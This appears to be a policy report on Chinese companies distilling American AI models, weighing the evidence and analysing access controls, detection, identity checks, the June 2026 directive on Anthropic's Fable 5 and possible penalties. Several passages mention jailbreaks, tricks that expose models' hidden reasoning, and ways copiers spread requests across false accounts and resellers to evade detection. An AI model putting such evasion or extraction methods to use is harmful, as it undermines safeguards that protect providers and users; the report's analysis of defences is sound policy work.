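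The most independent evidence comes from Chinese sources. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026), which summarises the investigation, says the practice has spread from academic research into commercial development. Some companies sell or build software that automates it, and specialist workers prepare the collected answers for training.

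Those documents come from sources that had no reason to help an American company make its case, so the review strongly supports the claim that distillation from American models is common in China. It is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, since Reuters points out that distillation is not illegal and that developers elsewhere do it too. A patent or job advertisement also shows only that a company wants to use answers from American models, not how much its own models gain from them.

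### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The strongest claim about performance comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Their joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knows about it. They consider distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI, rather than a supplement to it.

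For each company, the advisory lists American models and the skills the company wanted to copy, such as software engineering or legal work. It gives no token count for DeepSeek or Moonshot and does not explain how the agencies know which answers went into which model. The agencies may have secret sources. They may also depend heavily on the American companies, since Caixin Global says OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation. The advisory is therefore not clearly independent of those two companies' reports.

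The list for DeepSeek contains an obvious problem with dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 American models came out after that. DeepSeek did update both models several times, so later versions might explain the list:

| American model on the list | Public release | First DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
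|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

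The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the name of any OpenAI product. They could refer to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and the small versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

Later versions of DeepSeek's models can explain most of the list, but only if "V3" includes everything up to V3.2. R1 could not have learned from the newest models on the list, because DeepSeek last updated it in May 2025. The explanation also doesn't fit the agencies' own dates, since GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. Perhaps the agencies combined evidence about several DeepSeek models under the two best-known names. The list gives little support to the idea that answers from American models produced the original R1, the model that shook the stock market. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini were available in time, and none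 of these writes the long reasoning traces R1 became known for.

DeepSeek's own account also allows for some American influence. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add answers from OpenAI's models to V3's pretraining data, but that some web pages it collected contained many of them. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Both statements could be true, because DeepSeek's covers only pretraining.

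The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use. A company can train on its answers without creating a false account or bypassing access controls. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in general, but their list does not separate the legitimate cases from the others.

The main argument for the "critical core" claim is the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Alibaba would probably not have maintained thousands of accounts, and replaced them when Anthropic banned them, if it had gained nothing from the answers. But the cost suggests only that the answers were worth at least a modest amount to Alibaba. At $15 per million tokens and 2,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange, its 151 million exchanges would have cost between $4.5 million and $23 million at full price. In 2025 Alibaba promised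 to spend more than $50 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so it would pay $23 million for a fairly small improvement.

Benchmark results don't settle the matter either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, uses an index that combines more than 50 tests. On that index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, after R1, and about 9 in November 2025. Most of the American models on the DeepSeek list date from 2025, so the gap widened while DeepSeek was supposedly copying them, though it might have widened further without the copying. SCSP itself warns that a narrowing gap does not prove that distillation narrowed it, and accepts that Chinese developers have made real engineering gains.

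### Lambert's case for a modest effect

Nathan Lambert has made the most detailed case that distillation matters less than the agencies think. When Anthropic published its first report, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a large model. But in his analysis for Interconnects, he estimated that MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges held 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a meaningful difference in the stages after pretraining. His own team had fine-tuned the open-weight model Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens. He still didn't think distillation was crucial to what the Chinese companies could do.

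In the summer of 2026, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied answers are most useful in early fine-tuning, where they give a model its first examples of how to reason. They help especially when a developer enters a field in which American models are far ahead. His example is CritPt, a test of difficult physics problems. A developer could collect a strong model's solutions to such problems and use them in the early fine-tuning of its own model.

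Most of the work comes after fine-tuning on copied answers, when developers filter the model's own answers and run long rounds of reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning was almost the only step after pretraining, copied answers could account for much of the improvement. Companies now get more of it from reinforcement learning, so Lambert thinks distillation's share is shrinking. He also argues that Chinese developers could not afford to use the most expensive American models as graders throughout reinforcement learning, and would gain little if they did.

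Beren doubts that losing access to the best American models would hamper Chinese developers much. The strongest models are often not the best teachers for other models, and some of the better teachers are open-weight models that nobody can cut off. Both points support his argument. Interconnected expects only a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies.

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He thinks American companies should stop the abuse of their models through false identities and tricks that expose hidden reasoning. Ordinary distillation is standard practice among American developers too. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the output of Chinese open-weight ones. In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang published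 a letter with a similar message, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. All the signatories benefit from a large supply of open models.

Lambert has a stake in this question, since he built the Olmo models with data from other companies' models and worries about rules that would make such work risky. A bigger problem is that his numbers are now out of date. DeepSeek's use looked negligible at 150,000 exchanges, but 12.1 million in two weeks is substantial. His argument about the limits of fine-tuning holds up better. He estimates that a good fine-tuning set needs about a million prompts with high-quality answers. Alibaba made 151 times that many requests, and beyond some point, more answers of the same kind probably add very little.

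The experience of American startups and universities shows that access to a strong model for distillation is not enough to build another strong model. They have been able to buy answers from the same models for years, and many have trained on those answers, but very few have produced anything as good as the best Kimi or Qwen models. The comparison is partly unfair, because many of them had less money and fewer chips than Moonshot or Alibaba.

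### What Chinese developers invented or improved

Some strengths of Chinese models cannot come from an American model's answers. An API returns text, which does not reveal how the developer designed the network or kept its training stable. Chinese companies have published original work on both.

DeepSeek introduced a new attention mechanism in May 2024. While a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. DeepSeek's method compresses this information, and the company reported that its V2 model needed 93 percent less memory for it than its previous model. Each chip can therefore serve more customers at once, which is particularly valuable to a company with few chips. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, DeepSeek had already published the form of reinforcement learning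 that it later used for R1.

Moonshot's main contribution was a way to keep Muon stable when training very large models. Muon is a method of adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan published in 2024. Moonshot reported that it used the stabilized version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a long training run. The idea was partly American, but Moonshot got it from open publications and did the difficult engineering itself.

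Chinese developers also publish what they do after pretraining, and Lambert summarises the recipes for two models from early 2026. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text alone, then used reinforcement learning on text and images together. Zhipu put GLM-5 through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for work as an agent and for general use, and distilled from the model's own earlier stages so that it would keep skills it had already learned. These recipes show expertise, but they don't rule out American help, because both begin with fine-tuning, the step where answers copied from American models are most useful.

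Epoch AI expects companies with little compute to discover new methods more slowly than rivals with more, because many of the most important innovations, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute. On this view, Chinese researchers are very good at making known ideas cheaper, but the ideas usually come from American companies. Chinese models would then also owe something to American AI, but mostly to published research and the knowledge that an approach works, which neither chip controls nor account bans can do much to restrict.

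### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a difficult case for both sides. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. SCSP gives it 158 points on the index of tests, against 163 for Claude Fable 5, the best Anthropic model then open to the general public. K3 is too good to dismiss as a poor imitation, but Anthropic says Moonshot was using Claude heavily when K3 came out.

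The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale through a platform built to avoid detection. According to the technology site Noqta (2026), officials also accused the company of using banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand and threatened it with sanctions. In September, the three agencies repeated the distillation accusation and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

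The timing makes it hard to believe that K3 learned much from Fable in particular. Noqta dates Fable's launch to 1 July, 15 days before K3's. That may be the day Anthropic restored access after the government ordered it in June to block foreign users, in which case Moonshot could have started a few weeks earlier. At the rate Anthropic reports for DeepSeek in July, a company could collect about 13 million exchanges in 15 days. But Moonshot would then have had to filter them, fine-tune a very large model and do the reinforcement learning that follows. Lambert concludes that Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3's training, though they could help later models. Moonshot might have added a small amount of Fable data in a last round of fine-tuning, but the agencies claim much more than that.

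Anthropic's September report does not clearly support the agencies either. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable class or of the stronger, restricted Mythos class. That case was probably Zhipu's, because the report describes Zhipu trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and giving up because of Anthropic's safeguards. Its account of Moonshot names only Opus, the class below Fable. The agencies may know of another way Moonshot obtained Fable's answers, such as through a reseller, but they do not describe one.

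OpenAI's accusation can't explain K3's performance at launch, because the burst of activity OpenAI reported came on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot released the model.

Opus is a much more plausible teacher. Anthropic counted Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May onwards, so Moonshot had at least two months to use some of them before K3 came out. Outside researchers have found evidence consistent with this. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, eight researchers from seven institutions studied how developers could recover the hidden reasoning of American models. Thairath, a Thai newspaper, reports that the same team compared models on 90 questions and found K3's results notably similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model and Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show this similarity.

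The researchers did not conclude that Moonshot had distilled either model. Ninety questions are a small sample, and K3 could have picked up traits of American models from text on the web or from data Moonshot bought. It is also unclear why DeepSeek's model lacked this similarity, since Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practices. DeepSeek may have collected most of its exchanges too late to affect the model the researchers tested, or such a test may not always detect distillation.

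If Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude without telling them, a test of K3 through Moonshot's own service might partly measure Claude. Testers can avoid this by running K3's published weights on their own machines. They would then learn how capable K3 is, and so whether Moonshot has a model close to the American frontier.

K3's weights don't show how it became so capable. Even if every accusation against Moonshot is true, it is unclear how much K3 owes to Claude's answers and how much to Nvidia's newest chips, because a company that secretly trained on those chips would have needed the answers less. Moonshot could settle much of the dispute by publishing K3's fine-tuning data, as Lambert's team did for Olmo 3.

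## Restricting access to American AI services

Most service controls discourage copying by making it unlikely to succeed or too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than by threatening to punish the copier afterwards. This approach is called deterrence by denial. The lightest controls are the rules an AI company sets for its own customers. The heaviest so far is a government order of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off its two newest models everywhere for almost three weeks.

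### Regional and ownership bans

American AI companies differ in where they restrict access to their services. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in mainland China and Hong Kong. Google allows its services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. A regional ban alone is only a small obstacle to someone trying to copy a model, because the company mostly infers a customer's location from payment details and network addresses, and a reseller or foreign office can supply acceptable ones.

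Chinese companies can also buy American AI services through foreign subsidiaries, often legally. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list restricts only what the Pentagon buys and doesn't bar those firms from using American models. OpenAI allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in places where it thinks it can enforce its rules, though in June it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any company more than half owned by Chinese organisations, wherever it operates.

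A ban based on ownership forces a company that copies American models to hide its identity, which takes more effort than opening an office in Singapore. The ban also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong, such as programmers at a Chinese-owned games studio, and the American AI provider loses their business.

The Atlantic Council expects some companies to evade ownership bans, based on years of experience with similar rules in the spyware trade. When export controls restricted the Israeli spyware company QuaDream, it set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council therefore wants resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners all the way down the chain. It also wants officials to track the executives and owners of restricted companies, who can otherwise reappear under a new company name.

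### Identity checks

An identity check makes each false account harder to create. OpenAI introduced one in 2025 for API customers who want its most advanced models. It requires a government-issued identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign it reported to the Senate in June used about 25,000 false accounts. If each account had required its own identity document, Alibaba would have needed about 25,000 documents. This is possible, because people do sell the use of their identities, but it is slower and riskier than registering email addresses.

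Identity checks require honest customers to hand over personal documents and wait for approval. Some live in countries whose documents the developer does not accept, and others, such as journalists, may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The checks also miss anyone who buys through an intermediary, unless the intermediary does the same checks. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe services that combine many companies' models and automatically obscure information about the user, which leaves the developer unable to identify the reseller's customers.

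### Detecting unusual use

A company can also look for signs of copying in the requests it receives. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, throughput typical of a large business, and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Most people who pay a fixed monthly fee use only part of their allowance, so a whole team may be sharing a subscription that is used near its limit day and night.

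Counting requests per account works badly when a copier spreads them across many accounts. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges in that campaign come to about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day over 45 days, which is normal for someone who uses a chatbot at work. The suspicious users OpenAI found in late July averaged four prompts each over two days. To find such campaigns, a company has to compare accounts and look for shared payment methods, similar prompts or coordinated timing.

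The company must therefore keep its customers' conversations for a while and analyse them. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the purpose is to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The same records would help to detect distillation. The statement also says the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital with confidential data, for example, might prefer a supplier that keeps nothing.

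Detection also produces false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 percent of the copiers but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest customers. It flags 22,500 copiers and almost 50,000 honest customers, so more than two thirds of the flagged accounts are innocent. This problem arises whenever copiers are a small share of customers. Researchers who test models with thousands of similar prompts are especially likely to look suspicious.

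### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Some defences make a model's answers less useful for training other models. For example, a company can show users a model-written summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full trace. A 400-token summary would be less than 5 percent as long as R1's usual trace on a mathematics problem. It would probably leave out most of the failed attempts and corrections, from which a student model could learn to recover from mistakes.

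A copier can still train on the final answers, prompt the teacher model to reconstruct the steps, or trick it into revealing the original trace, as Anthropic and OpenAI both reported this year. It can also skip the traces and rely on reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, but it then needs more of its own compute. Honest customers pay for the hidden tokens but cannot read them, so a programmer has less evidence of where the model went wrong when it makes a mistake.

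The three agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. A company could send answers from a weaker model or alter the reasoning to make it less useful for training. Unlike a ban, this does not alert the copier that it needs a new account, and it may spoil data that the copier has paid for and will use more compute to train on. The agencies report that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Even if the checks work, the copier has to pay for them and discard some of its data.

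Altered answers are the most troubling of these defences for honest customers. A wrongly banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, but one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out. If the detector in the example above triggered altered answers instead of bans, almost 50,000 innocent customers could get worse software or medical information from a service they had paid for. A company could reduce the harm by altering only the reasoning text and keeping the final answers correct, but student models would then learn more from those answers.

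### Sharing warnings

When one company blocks someone who is copying its model, they can move to another company. The agencies say Chinese developers have automated this, so their requests switch routes when one stops working. The agencies recommend that AI developers, cloud companies and resellers combine their records, because a campaign that looks small to each of them may look large in the combined records.

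If companies share warnings quickly, a copier loses several routes at once and has to replace them all. But an honest customer could also lose access everywhere because of one company's mistake. Sharing customer records raises privacy questions, and competitors that jointly decide whom to refuse may violate competition law. Companies could limit these risks by sharing technical signs of a campaign, such as a recurring pattern of prompts, instead of customers' names.

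### How the defences add up

These defences work much better together than separately. A simple formula for the cost of one usable answer shows why:

c = (p + a / n) / (1 − s)

Here p is the price of an answer, a the cost of setting up an account, n the number of answers the copier collects before the company closes the account, and s the share of answers that are useless for training. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, p is 3 cents. In the Alibaba case, n is about 1,150. The table applies the formula to 28.8 million usable answers, with invented figures for the effect of each defence.

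| Defence | Cost per usable answer | Total cost | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; an account costs $1 | $0.03 | $0.9 million | 25,000 |
| Identity checks raise the cost of an account to $100 | $0.12 | $3.4 million | 25,000 |
| Detection closes each account after 100 answers | $0.04 | $1.2 million | 288,000 |
| Identity checks and detection | $1.03 | $30 million | 288,000 |
| Identity checks, detection, and half the answers spoiled | $2.06 | $59 million | 576,000 |

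Combining detection with identity checks makes the data more than 30 times as expensive. Either measure achieves little alone, because without identity checks a banned account can be replaced for almost nothing, and without detection each account lasts a long time. Alibaba could afford even $59 million, but it would also need more than half a million identities, which may be harder to get than the money. A smaller developer might collect fewer answers or use an open-weight model as the teacher.

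*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that people will find a way round any single point of control. It therefore suggests combining limits on the compute available for training powerful AI with controls on access to finished models.

### Why a service is harder to fence than a chip

One of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $40,000, which would buy more than 1.3 million answers at 3 cents each. A seller can afford to spend several hours investigating the buyer of a chip, and officials can later visit a building to check that the chip is there, but nobody can do this for each answer. Alibaba alone had about 25 times as many exchanges with Claude between May and July as the number of AI chips Nvidia will make this year. Most of an AI company's customers are strangers who sign up online and may spend $20 a month, so even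 a $10 identity check would use up half of the first month's income from such a customer.

A chip smuggler also needs ten times as many chips to supply ten companies as to supply one, but a reseller of AI answers can keep a copy of everything that passes through and sell the same collection to ten developers. The owner of the teacher model sees only one set of requests, which may have come from people with ordinary questions and no interest in training a model.

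A developer cannot recall saved answers either. They lose value when the developer replaces the model with a better one, but a few hundred thousand good examples can be enough to teach a skill, so detecting a campaign after two months may still be too late.

One advantage of selling a service rather than a chip is that the developer can refuse the next request within seconds. Service controls are therefore most useful for protecting new abilities, before copiers have collected many examples of them.

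### The control on model weights

The first American export control on AI models covered model weights, not services. In January 2025 the Biden administration added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the list of controlled technology. It applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have refused applications by default.

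Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the whole framework. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a November 2026 rule removed it and introduced licences for rented chips. BIS confirms in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the framework "has never been enforced".

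Even full enforcement of the control would not have prevented distillation or affected Alibaba's false accounts, because distillation does not need the teacher model's weights. The control could have stopped a company from installing its best model in a foreign data centre without permission, and it gave the government another law to use against anyone who sent the weights abroad.

### The June 2026 directive

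On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and restricted access to two running models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos, which was not open to the public, had the stronger cybersecurity skills. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop particular chip sales to China, but never on this scale.

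Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

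| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic switches off both models worldwide |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos only |
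| 30 June | Commerce removes the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access to Fable worldwide |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: Commerce's power to put interim controls on new technology that is essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not explain what those services might do with the models.

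The directive was about cyberattacks, not distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak of Fable that could help make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the jailbreak.

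Concern about China may have been part of the reason for the White House's export limits on Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes an unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. But it was unclear what evidence they had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Even if the suspicion was correct, using a model to attack computers is different from training a rival model on its answers.

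The directive would have been a poor defence against distillation in any case. It left Anthropic's Opus models available, and they are more plausible sources for distilling Kimi K3 than Fable is. A nationality rule also does little to stop people who already hide their identities to copy models. The worldwide shutdown kept Chinese developers from using Fable for 19 days, but only by blocking all users.

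Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic promised stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and closer cooperation with the government, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The new safeguards also affected honest users, because they sent some routine coding and debugging from Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8, as RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports.

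### Is using a model an export?

The government ended the directive before a court decided whether it was legal. The main question was whether an American company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's request. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which also suggests that many members thought BIS had no power over remote use.

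The Commerce Department could argue that letting someone query a model amounts to releasing the technology, because the answers can be used to train a copy, a process called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that this would work. Under export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, can count as an export. Showing them the object code, which computers run, does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, being able to reconstruct some of a model's abilities from its answers should not make every answer an export.

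Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that an answer explaining how to build a controlled cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. That could justify controlling particular answers, but it would hardly cover the millions of ordinary ones that someone distilling a model collects to teach another model programming or mathematics. The US government would probably need a new law to use export controls against distillation with confidence.

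Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but complained that the process was neither transparent nor based on clear technical facts. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the company cooperated instead of going to court, so the legal question remains open for the next order.

### Do access limits drive users away?

Allied governments reacted with alarm because Commerce had given their citizens and companies no exemption. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Canadian leaders also objected, according to *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026). Some customers who had built Fable into their daily work were interrupted mid-task. CEPA, a Washington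 think tank that studies European policy, adds that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks had taken a useful tool from the people who defend against them.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the online education company Coursera, argues that American policy is pushing allies away from American AI. A country that fears losing access has a reason to build its own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* draws a similar conclusion from the directive and argues that Chinese AI would likely benefit. CEPA says that European and Asian customers are already looking at alternatives, and that open models are appealing partly because no government can suddenly forbid their use.

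The history of satellite navigation gives this objection some support. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, a close ally, built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think allies could similarly build their own frontier AI, since they can never be completely sure of American promises. Losing foreign users would also matter for chip policy if countries that stopped relying on American models began buying Chinese chips to run Chinese models.

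Most countries can't easily replace American models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Small and medium-sized countries can run models in their own data centres and decide how to use them, but they can't train new ones as fast as the leaders. A group of rich countries might do better if they shared the cost.

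Chinese open-weight models are a more realistic alternative, though they are weaker at some of the tasks that worried Washington. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. With its safeguards on, an American model may refuse security research tasks that K3 would do. China could withhold its next models, but it cannot take back weights that users have already downloaded.

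The objection is therefore strong against sudden, broad orders like the one in June, which hit allies as hard as rivals, but much weaker against measures aimed at false accounts and Chinese-owned developers. Anthropic's ban on Alibaba gives a French bank little reason to leave Anthropic, though the bank might leave if identity checks became intrusive or if it suspected that some of the answers it received had been altered. Graylin and Rosenwasser raise a more basic doubt about whether export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right that controls cannot, even a well-designed limit only delays that spread, and Washington has to weigh the delay against the loss of customers and goodwill.

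Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate guarantees of access, which would answer part of Ng's objection. Allies currently have little basis for negotiating. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release, but the administration had not published the resulting framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether American companies could still share them with foreign governments.

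## The case for punishing abuse of American AI services

Company defences try to make copying too difficult or expensive. A government can also use deterrence by punishment, threatening to penalise an act even if nobody can prevent it. During 2026 the White House, Congress and the Treasury took steps towards punishing unauthorised distillation. Supporters of penalties still disagree about exactly what the offence is.

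### The foundry and the storefront

The case for penalties begins with a gap in the hardware-only strategy. Restricting chips limits a developer's computing power, but the developer can still buy answers from the finished models of companies that had enough chips. If it has too few chips to work out how to teach its own model a skill, it can use those answers as examples of the skill.

In support of a House bill on model theft, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says China gets round the chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own". That goes too far, because copied answers replace only part of a model's training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, more carefully treats distillation as one of several responses to the chip shortage, alongside smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware.

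A company that rents chips pays by the hour, as it might for a service, but can train any model it likes, as it could with chips of its own. A government could control both chip exports and AI services and still miss a Chinese developer renting a cluster in Malaysia, which is why the November 2026 rule had to cover such rentals separately.

Penalties for abusing American AI services would not affect distillation from open-weight models, because anyone can train on these models' answers without the developer knowing. Some of the best teacher models in the distillation experiments were Chinese open-weight models.

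Comparing this abuse to theft can mislead, because someone who copies a model through its API usually pays for the answers, and the seller still has the model afterwards. The wrong, if there is one, is giving a false identity or breaking the conditions of sale. Which of these a government punishes greatly affects who gets caught.

### Harm, defences and proof

Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute makes the fullest argument for penalties in *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in Just Security. His argument depends on five claims: that the abuse is harmful, that AI companies cannot stop it alone, that investigators can identify the offenders, that the offenders have something to lose, and that they would believe a threat to take it away.

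Khawam describes two kinds of harm. American developers spend billions on training and recover the money by selling access, so a rival that copies a model's skills and gives them away undercuts them. Copied skills can also reach China's armed forces, which have signed dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Those contracts count as harm from distillation only to the extent that answers from American models improved DeepSeek's, which Khawam accepts is difficult for outsiders to measure.

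Bahrad Sokhansanj considers that uncertainty a reason for restraint. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), first published by Lawfare, proposes that a government AI testing centre study whether distillation improves dangerous skills and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. Stronger measures could follow if the study found a serious risk. This is sensible advice for a new law that would last for decades, but it is less persuasive as a reason to tolerate tens of thousands of false accounts in the meantime, since running them is dishonest whatever the student model learns.

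The claim that companies cannot protect themselves looked stronger in early 2026 than it does now. Khawam wrote in March that copiers replaced banned accounts within hours and that technical defences amounted to "triage". In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. If that is right, defences can do more than Khawam thought. It would also support his claim about harm, because the safeguards would be unlikely to have delayed Zhipu unless it benefited from American models' answers.

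Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a developer can buy other people's saved conversations with an American model. The model owner's defences cannot block a sale between two other parties, so the threat of punishment may be the only way to discourage it.

The government could also improve defences without punishing anyone. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Khawam says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share only limited information about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that they could share warnings about cyberattacks, and Khawam's institute has asked for a similar statement on distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026)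 describes an October proposal for NIST, the federal standards agency, to help companies counter distillation.

Identifying an offender is easier than proving what it did with the answers. Anthropic says it has traced accounts to particular researchers, and BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, to put a company on the Entity List. But account records don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves the American server. To show that a company trained a model on the answers, officials need either a source inside the company or an inference. If they rely on inference, they are likely to make mistakes, as the three agencies did when they named American models as sources for DeepSeek models that had come out earlier.

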